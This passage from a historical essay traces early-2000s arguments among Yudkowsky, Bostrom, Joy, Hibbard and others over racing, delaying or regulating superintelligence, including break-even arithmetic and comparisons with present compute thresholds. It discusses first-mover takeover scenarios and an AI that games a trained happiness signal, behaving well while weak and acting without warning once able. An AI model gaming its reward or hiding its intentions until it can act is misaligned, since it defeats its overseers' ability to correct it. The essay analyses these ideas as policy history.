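2. The first one to cross some threshold will decide the outcome for everyone.
3. No rule can bind every group that might be first.
4. A rule that binds only some groups will mostly slow the careful ones.
5. Computing power will keep growing in the meantime, so less and less capable people will be able to build an AI.
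6. A careful team can make its AI safe without losing much speed.
7. Therefore the best policy is to help a careful team finish first.

The first-mover effect is only the second premise, and by itself it supports caution as much as haste. If one machine will determine the future, an extra year to prepare before somebody switches it on is extremely valuable. The effect also makes the third premise matter more, because a single violation would be enough to defeat a treaty, whereas if change were gradual, other countries could respond to the advantage a violator gained.

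Premises four and five make delay look harmful as well as difficult. Without premise four, an imperfectly enforced rule might slow careless developers as much as careful ones and gain everyone some time. Waiting would not put the technology within reach of less capable groups without premise five. Both premises are claims about laws, companies and computers, and neither follows from claims about how suddenly an AI might improve.

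### Differential technological development

Bostrom was working on the same problem at the same time, and in *Existential Risks* (2002) he proposed a broader policy called "differential technological development". It meant trying to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for instance, governments would promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

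This policy also involves speeding up selected technologies. Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligence could help people develop defences quickly after the first dangerous replicators appeared, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, which would matter to anyone who preferred that route to superintelligence.

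Bostrom and Yudkowsky also agreed about bans, up to a point. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do limited harm, but a single release of self-replicating machines could end humanity. He limited his doubts about watertight bans to technologies that do not need rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Computer chips come from large plants, so a limit on hardware was a possible exception for AI. Yudkowsky had dismissed that option with little more than his challenge about nuclear weapons.

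Bostrom imagined a case in nanotechnology where a leading laboratory had built the first assembler, other laboratories would soon follow, and dangerous replicators were much easier to make than defences. He called for international regulation to temporarily restrict the uses of assemblers, rather than advising the most careful laboratory to hurry. The regulation would involve thorough monitoring, pressure on countries that refused to join and, as a last resort, military force. Even though a single violation could be fatal, he concluded that governments should try to prevent one for a limited time. Others in the circle could reject military threats and still see that the first-mover problem had more than one possible answer.

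Bostrom and Yudkowsky were in close contact. Bostrom had presented an earlier version of the paper in Palo Alto in April 2001, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* used his ranking of existential risks, which placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven sudden disasters. But Yudkowsky graded relinquishment, regulation and acceleration separately, so he did not grade the combination that Bostrom recommended.

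### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky (2006) gave the argument its most influential form in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The draft is dated 31 August 2006, and Oxford University Press published the book in 2008. Yudkowsky thanked Hanson, Bostrom and Bill Hibbard, a scientist who had proposed regulating AI, for their comments. He wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

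The chapter classifies strategies as local, majoritarian or unanimous. Which kind can work depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do.

| What AIs can do | Strategy that could work | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| No single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and a friendly majority can contain the rest | Majoritarian | Make most AIs friendly, perhaps with the help of laws |
| Friendly AIs and human institutions can contain the dangerous ones, however many there are | Easy local | Build a friendly AI and choose it as an ally |
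| The first AI past a threshold decides the outcome | Difficult local | Make the first AI friendly, at the first attempt |
| A single AI can destroy humanity, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous | Ensure that nobody ever builds a dangerous one |

Yudkowsky accepted that regulation could work in a majoritarian world, where safety requires most people, but not all, to cooperate. A legislature might require researchers to publish their safety strategies, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. Some mistakes would still happen, but society would survive them, as it survives ordinary crime. In the unanimous case, where a single failure would be catastrophic, he thought humanity was doomed because someone would eventually fail, just as a person who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

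Yudkowsky considered a first-mover effect the most likely case because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence. His example was humans, who are closely related to chimpanzees but crossed certain thresholds a little earlier and ended up with all the technology. Whether AI was likely to make such a jump is a separate question with its own evidence. Yudkowsky thought the answer was a fact about possible minds, which people could no more change by voting than they could change the speed of light.

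Eliezer Yudkowsky's division of strategies into local, majoritarian and unanimous made local plans look far more practical. A hundred million dollars is hard to raise, he wrote, but much easier to get than a global political change. A majoritarian campaign might take decades and would need luck and many people's whole careers. But he called slowing a dangerous technology a "difficult majoritarian strategy", while halting one usually needed an "impossible unanimous strategy". People can easily miss this difference when they treat "ban", "pause" and "regulate" as the same proposal.

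### Does preparing for a first mover do any harm?

Yudkowsky did not claim to be certain about sharp jumps, and his argument that a cautious person should prepare for a first mover was meant to hold even if he was wrong about them. He reasoned that plans made for slow AI would fail catastrophically if there were a first-mover effect, whereas preparing for a first mover would do little harm if there were none, because people could then switch to making most AIs friendly and the technical work would still be useful.

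This is a sensible way to reason under uncertainty. Engineers do the same when they design a bridge for heavier traffic than they expect. This reasoning also answers the complaint that the circle never considered what would happen if its forecast was wrong. It is largely right for research, because a theory of how to give a machine reliable goals would be valuable whether one machine took over in a week or a thousand companies improved theirs over thirty years.

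Preparing for a first mover can mean either doing safety research or trying to finish first, and trying to finish first can add risk in a way that research does not. As an invented example, suppose that a team with no close rivals would test its system for two years and then run a 20% risk of catastrophe. With a rival three months behind, it tests for only three months and runs a 35% risk. If the rival started work because the team had announced that the winner would decide the future, then the team's attempt to finish first has added 15 percentage points of risk. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* also accepted that a shorter lead would leave less time for caution. In it, Yudkowsky advised that if programmers brought their AI to full power in controlled stages, they should go fast enough not to give a careless project a significant advantage, and that they should go faster the shorter their lead.

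Racing could do damage whether or not there is a first-mover effect. If there is one, every group that believes itself careful has a reason to hurry, and several such groups can push one another into taking risks that none of them wants. If there isn't, they take those risks for an advantage that doesn't exist. A defender of the Singularity Institute could fairly reply that a few people with little money hardly affected the pace of AI, and that companies and armies would compete anyway. That is a good reply for a small research group, but it is weaker as general advice, because everyone who accepts the first-mover argument has the same reason to race.

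Switching plans later also loses time. Yudkowsky wrote that majoritarian strategies could take decades. If people spend twenty years on a local plan and then discover that AI is advancing gradually, they cannot go back and build the political movement they now need. They could have started some of that work in parallel with few resources, such as drafting reporting rules or training a few officials.

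The other half of the asymmetry also needs qualifying. A law designed for slow AI would be inadequate if one secret project could leap ahead, but it would leave people worse off than no law only if it displaced better work or held back careful projects more than careless ones. The local plan can also fail catastrophically in the world Yudkowsky designed it for, because the team has to succeed at the first attempt. The case against delay therefore depends on how much damage a failed delay would do, and Yudkowsky had put numbers on that five years earlier.

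### The numbers in the Leitl exchange

Eugen Leitl persistently criticized Yudkowsky's plan. In April 2001 he compared it to letting children play football on a minefield. He thought Joy was right about the danger, but he proposed to "just hold the horses until we're ready" rather than calling for permanent relinquishment.

On 30 April Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Keeping AI at bay* that nobody could eliminate existential risk, only minimise it. People who cannot tolerate any such risk, he argued, will prefer a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk to a certain 20% risk. The gamble is much worse:

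(1% × 0%) + (99% × 60%) = 59.4%

A 20% risk faced for certain is about a third of that. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* has a similar example, in which people accept a 95% chance of a 90% risk, or 85.5% overall, in the hope of avoiding a 20% risk. The arithmetic in both examples is correct, but the figures are meant to illustrate a mistake in reasoning, not to estimate the actual danger.

The same arithmetic gives the chance of success at which delay becomes the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that delay succeeds, *f* the risk if it fails, and *r* the risk of going ahead. If successful delay removes the danger entirely, as in Yudkowsky's example, the total risk of trying it is (1 − *p*) × *f*. Delay breaks even when this equals *r*, so

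*p* = 1 − *r*/*f*

With *r* at 20% and *f* at 60%, delay needs more than a two-thirds chance of success to lower the overall risk. If failed delay leaves the risk at only 25%, it needs more than a 20% chance. The last column of the table uses the more cautious assumption that a 5% risk remains even when delay succeeds.

| Risk if delay fails | Break-even chance, if success removes all risk | Break-even chance, if success leaves a 5% risk |
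|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 73% |
| 40% | 50% | 57% |
| 30% | 33% | 40% |
| 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

In the bottom row, failed delay does no harm, so any chance of success makes delay worth trying (setting aside other drawbacks, such as a longer wait for AI's benefits). In the top row, delay is worth trying only if it will probably work. People who agree exactly about the danger of AI and the chance of a successful treaty can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what happens when a treaty fails.

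If delay has only the 1% chance of success that Yudkowsky gave it, going ahead is better whenever a failed delay would raise the risk above about 20.2%. But 1% was his estimate of the chance of avoiding all existential risk, which he thought Joy wanted, whereas Leitl had asked for time. A delay can partly succeed, by giving researchers three extra years or slowing half of the leading projects, and treating it as a gamble between perfect safety and disaster leaves out those results.

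Yudkowsky argued that failed delay could triple the risk because rogue factions would develop AI or nanotechnology in secret. Suppose that a careful project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 70% chance. If a careful project is certain to finish first, the risk is 20%. The risk would reach 60% only if failed delay cut the chance of a careful project finishing first from 100% to 20%. If that chance fell only to 90%, the risk would be 25%. The argument therefore depends on how much rules slow careful projects relative to careless ones, as well as on premise four, that rules mostly slow the careful.

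The comparison also depends on whether going ahead guarantees that a careful project wins. If careful and careless projects start with equal chances, going ahead carries a 45% risk. Even if failed delay still raises the risk to 60%, the chance of success that delay needs to break even drops from two thirds to a quarter, because a failed delay can add less risk when going ahead is already more dangerous. Yudkowsky himself later called for governments to shut AI development down, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, and *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes working out how to halt superintelligence as a main part of his institute's governance strategy.

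Leitl and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in June 2002. In *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Yudkowsky explained more fully why he expected delay to backfire. He argued that attempts to slow research would affect non-profit and university projects before commercial ones, commercial projects before military ones, and democracies before rogue states. This order is plausible, since a university obeys rules that a secret military laboratory can ignore, but others are possible. The largest projects may be the easiest for officials to find, and a ban that frightens investors could hurt a reckless start-up more than a patient research institute.

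Leitl treated enforcement of a ban as a separate question, to be dealt with "in due time". Yudkowsky called it "the crux of the entire issue", with good reason, because a delay that nobody can enforce will fail. Yudkowsky repeatedly asked for a concrete scenario, and Leitl replied that he did not have one. Leitl had once suggested that a small group of uploaded humans should hold off on enhancing themselves while they scanned a few million other people. He later said this was only a sample scenario, which left his proposal too vague to judge.

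They also disagreed about who had to prove what. Leitl said he was "not required to prove anything" because Yudkowsky was the one who wanted to do something extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky refused to play "burden-of-proof tennis" and pointed out that Leitl was the one proposing a new regulation. But in 2001 Yudkowsky had set a burden of his own, telling Leitl to explain why slowing down decreases risk in at least as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it increases risk. Yudkowsky's policy chapter did explain how delay could backfire, and Leitl offered nothing comparable. However, the chapter did not estimate how far a failed delay would reduce a careful project's chance of finishing first. Without that estimate, a reader could not tell whether delay needed a two-thirds chance of success or a one-fifth chance to be worth trying.

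## Who argued for regulation or delay, and how were they answered?

Leitl wanted more time but had no plan for getting it. Other critics of the race to build AI offered more detail. The most famous was Bill Joy, whose essay had set off much of the argument.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned *Wired* readers about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He had helped design three families of microprocessor and insisted he was no Luddite. In autumn 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with machines, and the conversation worried him. Then a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, which convinced him that computers could keep improving for another thirty years. He thought that by 2030 they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that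 somebody could use them to build an intelligent robot.

Joy mainly feared that these technologies could copy themselves and that small groups could use them. Like Drexler, he thought they would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them. He rejected Drexler's active shields because a shield able to find and destroy replicators might malfunction and attack the biosphere. He also rejected leaving Earth, because it would abandon most people and the danger might follow those who left. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, and described it as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

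Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons took an enormous effort to invent, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so a country that invented them would be arming its enemies. This reasoning goes against the first-mover argument, because it makes being first dangerous. It applies to AI only if the first superintelligence would leave other people free to build their own. The precedent was also weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme to make them for years afterwards.

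Joy called verification difficult but not "unsolvable". He admitted that the new technologies do not divide neatly into civilian and military uses, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies, online and on site. In return, companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. But he never listed the research that should stop, so a reader could not tell whether he wanted to forbid faster chips, learning programs or only robots that build other robots.

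Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that people would develop these technologies whatever Joy said, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Yudkowsky answered that there was no "we" able to make such a decision. Meanwhile, subscribers to the Extropians list were arguing about whether anyone could enforce one.

### The "Turing Police"

In October 2000 Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, doubted that any "Turing Police" (a name from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*) would exist to hunt down illegal AIs. He asked whether the government would "watch every line of code that every hacker on the planet types in". He also thought governments would never outlaw a kind of software that already had a huge market.

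Hal Finney disagreed. He expected progress to be slow and companies to sell each improvement, so the public would see AI coming and might demand restrictions. If governments imposed them, he argued, the hackers would have to cooperate anonymously across the world on something far harder than any open-source project, for a distant and uncertain reward. Only people with an ideological commitment to AI would bother, and their work would go much more slowly than open research. He thought they were unlikely to succeed, but stressed that this was a prediction and that he did not want AI research to stop.

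Finney's reply is a good answer to the fear of a lone hacker, but it does not address armies or hostile states, which can pay their staff and do not need to work anonymously.

Leitl took a middle position in the same thread. He opposed any regulation until AI approached a "threat threshold", which he thought depended on hardware. He argued that even perfect software could not exceed human intelligence below a certain level of memory and speed, although the internet as a whole already had enough capacity. He admitted that enforcement would be oppressive and violent, and that beyond an early point it would provoke more rebellion than it prevented. He left the rules to professionals because he was not being paid to write them.

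Yudkowsky asked what Leitl would count as a "win". If governments outlawed nanotechnology, AI and uploading, how would people then get past the danger, and where would they be afterwards? Anyone who proposes a delay needs to say what would follow it. Another subscriber, James Rogers, called regulation fruitless and also opposed it on principle, and better enforcement could not have met that second objection.

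### Hibbard's charge

The longest dispute about regulation began in May 2003, when Bill Hibbard posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to SL4 and to a mailing list for AI researchers. Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had written a book about making AI safe, accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring "the importance of the political process in creating safe AI" (Hibbard, 2003).

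The institute hoped that the brightest researchers would lead, but Hibbard replied that researchers would not own the machines. Wealthy organisations would read their discoveries, buy them or hire the researchers, and governments might seize the work. The dangerous AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers", not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give theirs the goal of gaining power. He argued that only a strong public movement could force companies and governments to protect everyone else, through laws and an agency to enforce them.

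Yudkowsky answered the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". In his view, people who wanted an AI to serve their own narrow interests did not understand AI well enough to make it serve anybody, and would destroy the world by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI values could make those values fair to the whole species, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would do anything "small and mean". He added that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers knew enough to write the guidelines themselves.

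The last point, like Yudkowsky's objections of 2001, counts against laws about design but much less against laws that require unqualified projects to stop. The fear of accidents doesn't count against regulation, since most rules about aircraft exist to prevent accidents. Yudkowsky also offered little evidence that technical understanding makes people generous, and an engineer can understand a machine perfectly and still want it to favour one country.

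Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. One was that an AI's power is proportional to its computing resources and that everyone has much the same designs. Others were that there would be no "first" AI and no hard takeoff, and that officials could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. If an AI could not rapidly improve itself, he wrote, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

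Hibbard said he had never called AI safety easy, and asked where Yudkowsky got the idea that he ruled out a first AI. He added that officials already checked the designs of nuclear power stations. He agreed that governments can be incompetent, but thought that unsafe AI was "a sure thing" without democratic control.

### Goertzel's remark about takeoff

On 23 May Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, suggested that the two sides were really disagreeing about whether AI would have a hard or soft takeoff. Some thought a hard takeoff, following a radical insight in AI design, was reasonably likely. Others expected a soft takeoff, and he said government regulation and careful peer review were "potentially relevant" only for them. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find reassuring.

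Hibbard's reply of 26 May largely confirmed this. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, because no current research was making progress on connecting words to the experience of seeing, hearing and touching things. He expected the Singularity to come years or decades after those machines. He thought science fiction had taught people to fear AI, so they would demand action once machines surprised them with their intelligence. Until then he opposed regulation as "counter-productive". He conceded that regulation would come too late if events moved too fast for the public to react.

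Takeoff speed therefore explains much of the dispute, but not all of it. A law that waits for warning signs would fail in a fast takeoff, but a hardware limit already in place could still work, and may matter more if there will be no warning. The two men also disagreed about whether officials could judge a design and how far to trust voters, and a slow takeoff would not have settled either question.

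In the same message, Hibbard set out three choices: prohibit AI, as Joy wanted; leave it unregulated, as the institute and most SL4 members wanted; or regulate it. He thought prohibition was impossible because people would want AI's benefits and outlaws would build it anyway. He then answered the main objections to regulation.

Hibbard also responded to the claim that rules would slow careful projects and let careless ones win. He argued that outlaws would be slow too, because they would have to hide their computers, staff and network traffic, while companies and agencies that obeyed the law would have far greater resources. The American government alone spent about $2.3 trillion a year, and he could imagine it paying for a safe AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. This answered the claim directly and went further than Leitl had. Hibbard was less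 convincing about countries that refused to regulate. He called them "a disturbing problem" and hoped that there would be fewer dictatorships by the time it mattered.

### One enforceable regulation

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said this challenge had "so far defeated every single proponent of AI regulation". The test was fair, since the regulation didn't have to guarantee safety and the government didn't have to succeed in enforcing it.

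Hibbard replied on 29 May that he had no experience of law or politics and that professionals would have to refine his ideas. His rule applied to any machine that could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second and that learned, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. Such a machine would need to have "human happiness" as its only initial goal. He guessed that *N* might be 10¹⁵. He wanted it high enough to exclude ordinary computing and low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. Harmless learning programs that needed more speed could apply for exemptions.

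He described two ways to enforce it. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, though the project might include private contractors and several competing designs. In the milder version, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were obeying the rule, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews.

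Hibbard proposed to find illegal projects by controlling chips. "Computing chips are widely available," he wrote, "but chip factories aren't." An industry alliance was already discussing how to build copyright protection into every chip. He opposed that plan but thought manufacturers could build a similar mechanism into any chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N*. The chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem and shut down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, manufacturers could sell the fastest chips only to inspected computing centres.

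The police would also recruit informers, because an ambitious AI project needs many experts, who can be bribed or may quarrel and report one another. International treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit, and new bodies would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

Hibbard thought all this would be necessary only until a safe AI arrived and took over the problem. This answered the question Yudkowsky had asked Leitl in 2000 about how the delay would end. Yudkowsky wanted much the same ending, but he and Hibbard disagreed about whether an elected government or a small non-profit group should control the project to build that AI.

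### The trouble with happiness

Yudkowsky answered about an hour and a half later. Hibbard wanted experts in human behaviour to train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would then try to produce what the program recognised. According to passages Hibbard quoted the next day, Yudkowsky objected that a drug inducing euphoria would satisfy this goal, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. He argued that the AI would appear to work well while it was too weak to replace people with mannequins, and would replace them without warning once it could.

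Hibbard thought that an intelligent machine would learn that long-term happiness depends on family, food, freedom and friends, just as a baby's simple pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. An AI can understand exactly what people want and still pursue whatever its designers taught it to pursue, just as a student can understand a subject and still cheat to get a higher mark. Greater intelligence makes the problem worse because the AI gets better at finding ways to produce the signal it was trained on. In May 2004, Yudkowsky gave a simpler example in an online conversation: an AI that learns to make people smile and ends up covering the universe with little smiley faces. He and Hibbard were still arguing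 about it in June 2006, when Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky relied on particular examples and had not shown a general problem.

The flaw was fatal to the strict version of the plan as written, because that version would have closed every other project and put a government's full resources behind a single goal that might kill everyone. But the limit, the chip controls and the inspectors did not depend on that goal. Although Hibbard never proposed them separately, a legislature could have used them to enforce a different rule, or to stop anyone from building such machines for ten years.

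Yudkowsky's other objection was to lawmakers. He wrote that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that democracy gives people an illusion of infallibility. A week earlier another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, had argued that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky also joked that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. The joke had a serious point, since it showed that he could think of a rule that would make people safer if someone enforced it.

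Hibbard's website has only extracts of Yudkowsky's replies, with ellipses where Hibbard cut text. The extracts don't mention chips, factories or inspectors, but Yudkowsky may have discussed them in the passages Hibbard cut.

### How 10¹⁵ compares with present rules

Laws about powerful AI now use similar kinds of thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also uses 10²⁶.

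| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's plan (2003) | Speed of a learning machine | 10¹⁵ per second | Required goal and inspection, with a licence or a government monopoly |
| EU AI Act | Total operations in training | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce risks |
| California law | Total operations in training | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents |
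| Biden's order (revoked) | Total operations in training | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| Biden's order (revoked) | Speed of a computing cluster | 10²⁰ per second | Reports to the government |

Hibbard's number is a speed, whereas most of the others are total numbers of operations, so comparing them requires a length of time. A machine running at exactly 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations, and about 320 years to reach the European threshold. By this measure, Hibbard's limit looks extremely strict. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, runs at roughly that speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. A data centre with 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

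Hibbard's limit seemed generous in 2003. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in a facility similar to one that ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, about the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest computer in the world, and he set the limit 25 times higher. A supercomputer first passed it in 2008, although he had thought that real machine intelligence might be decades away.

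He was right about several things that matter more than the number: the most powerful AI would need large and expensive facilities, officials could count operations without understanding a design, and only a few factories made the necessary chips. American export rules already restricted computers by their speed, so governments were familiar with the idea of counting operations.

The worst flaw is the fixed limit, because chips kept improving. Hibbard thought 10¹² operations per second would be plenty for home users and wanted to restrict anything faster. The AI processor in Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, from 2023, performs 35 times as many, so the phone's owner would have needed to visit an inspected computing centre to use it. Under his broad definition of learning, a spam filter on a fast enough machine would also have needed an exemption. Unless someone kept raising the limit, inspectors would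 have spent their time on millions of harmless devices. The European law lets the European Commission amend its threshold, while Hibbard said only that strategy must be adaptable.

A limit on computing speed has some advantages over a limit on total training computation. It applies while an AI is in use, not only while it is being trained. Hibbard's limit would also be hard to evade by running a slower machine for longer. A machine running just below the limit for a year would perform about 3 × 10²² operations, a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

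Splitting the work among small machines was a more serious loophole. Hibbard's own list of "wild cards" included the possibility of Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles. Each console performed about 6 billion operations per second, far too few to trigger the chip controls, but together they would have reached six times the limit. Connecting them well enough to work on one problem would have been very hard in 2003. Another wild card was an AI that reached human level with only 10¹¹ operations per second. Better software can get around any fixed limit, including the present ones, by needing less computing power.

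### Regulation at the Singularity Summits

Three years later, Hibbard noticed that nobody on the programme of the first Singularity Summit seemed likely to argue for regulating AI. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) asked the organisers to include someone who held that view, even if they disagreed with it. The programme did include a critic, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, but he wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether, which left out the positions between a total ban and no rules.

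Hibbard (2006) also submitted a question for the event, *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and let it take over the world "before governments have time to react". If not, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce Yudkowsky's design without a government.

He had suggested James Hughes as a speaker. Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a group of left-leaning transhumanists. He agreed that the discussion of superintelligence had given regulation "too little attention". He wanted moderate rules, partly because they might reduce the danger and head off calls for a complete ban.

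The organisers did invite Hughes the following year. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) told the summit in San Francisco that people need a licence to drive a car, so they might also need one to use an equally dangerous AI. He said that only governments should own nuclear weapons, and that perhaps only accountable democratic governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. He added that some technology might need to be banned, and that perhaps it was not always "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity".

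Hughes also mentioned existing institutions. Under the 1996 Wassenaar Arrangement, some forty countries had agreed to control exports of certain weapons and of technologies with military uses, including supercomputers and encryption software. Security companies had global networks for detecting computer viruses, and he wanted governments to extend them to look for AIs that had escaped or evolved on the internet. That week researchers were studying the Storm Worm, a malicious program that had infected up to two million computers and attacked people who tried to examine it. The worm was nowhere near human intelligence, but Hughes thought programs as clever as rats or cockroaches could do plenty of damage.

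He admitted that, under his plan, police hunting for dangerous AI would probably need powerful AI themselves, and might control it no better than a soldier controls an elephant on a battlefield. He expected his audience to object that an AI could turn itself into a god in "3.5 seconds", and replied that if this was possible, people should discuss how to prevent it. He compared faith in Friendly AI to religious hopes for a saviour, and mocked the idea that "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" would solve the world's problems. The religious comparison describes how some believers felt, but it doesn't show that their technical arguments were wrong.

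### The treaty objection of 2010

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had a short official explanation of why it did not campaign for restrictions. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) mentioned Joy's call for global regulation, but argued that a well-designed AI could help cure diseases and reduce the risk of nuclear war. They added that the prospect of these benefits, together with AI's competitive advantages, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". The institute therefore focused on promoting Friendly AI.

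This was milder than what Yudkowsky had written in 2001. The paper did not call a treaty impossible or say that a failed one would increase the danger. Its list of subjects for researchers to study also included international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

The reasoning is sensible, since a country that expects AI to make it rich and powerful has a strong motive to cheat. But the benefits are mainly an argument against a permanent ban. A treaty that delayed AI for ten years would also delay the cures, and people would die in the meantime, but it would not give up the cures for good. The paper's own account of the danger also suggested a reason to limit hardware. It warned that AI would improve suddenly because a glut of computers would let it run many copies of itself at high speed. A treaty that reduced the glut might have slowed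 that process, even if the main obstacle to AI was software, as the paper held.

Members of LessWrong were discussing regulation in the same year, mostly as a possible nuisance. Lebovitz (2010) asked in *Is independent AI research likely to continue to be legal?* whether the Singularity Institute should prepare for a government that restricted its work. One reply was that such a law was too unlikely to be worth much thought, and another was that nobody could stop AI research anyway. These readers already considered the question closed. One remembered that Yudkowsky had explained why outlawing AI research made no sense, and offered ten points of "karma", the site's measure of approval, to anyone who could find the link. Another member supplied it, along with *Creating Friendly AI* and an SL4 thread from 2003.

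Academic writers were also divided. LessWrong's *regulation and ai risk* records that John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments should pay for safe AI research instead of regulating, partly because of the danger of an arms race. In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards for AI experiments, like those universities use for medical research.

### Applying the four tests

| Proposal | Specific enough? | Answered with reasons? | Same burden of proof? | What changed later? |
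|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's relinquishment | Partly: inspections and an oath, but no list of forbidden research | Yes, mainly about enforcement | Partly: critics explained how their own plan could win, but not how likely that was | The most powerful AI came to need vast data centres, which are hard to hide |
| Hibbard's regulation | Yes | Yes about the goal; little survives about the rest | No | Computing power proved more important than his critics expected |
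| Hughes's licensing | No: he named no threshold, agency or penalty | Unclear | Hughes raised the main difficulty himself | Companies now sell general-purpose systems that an agency could test |
| A restrictive treaty | No: the 2010 paper assessed no particular treaty | Briefly | No | Competition has grown, so the objection still applies |

Hibbard's plan is the most revealing case because he did what his critic asked. Yudkowsky wanted an enforceable rule from him, but admitted in the same dispute that the theory of Friendly AI was "confessedly incomplete" and that lacking the full specification was alarming. Both men's plans were unfinished and had a possibly fatal gap, but Yudkowsky treated the gap in Hibbard's as a further reason to distrust regulation and the gap in his own as work still to do. He had argued in 2001 that a small group can correct a theory more easily than a legislature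 can correct a law, and he could have defended the difference that way. That argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how likely the group is to finish in time.

Yudkowsky and colleagues also judged the treaty more strictly than the alternative, which was to design an AI that keeps its goals while rewriting itself. They objected that the treaty would be hard to enforce, but did not compare this with the difficulty of designing such an AI, which nobody knew how to do.

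New evidence explains part of the later interest in Hibbard's approach. In 2003 Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that an AI's power depends on its computing resources and that everyone has access to similar designs. Large language models have since become much more capable as companies applied more computing power to them, and rival companies have used similar methods. Regulators therefore had a better reason to count operations in 2023 than Hibbard could give them in 2003. Hibbard had already pointed out that chip factories were few and large, so regulators did not need new evidence for that.

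## Was there good reason to expect one project to leap ahead?

In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that if an AI could not rapidly improve itself, he might treat the whole problem as ordinary politics. His case against regulation and delay therefore depended on two predictions, that AI would at some point start to improve extremely fast and that a single project would pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it. The early writers often treated these as one prediction, although a whole industry can speed up without any firm leaving the others behind.

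### An argument about doubling times

An early version of the forecast appeared in an essay that Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager. Suppose that computers become as capable as the engineers who design them, and that a team of such computers takes two years to double computing speed. The team now thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

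After four years, the speed in this model is infinite.

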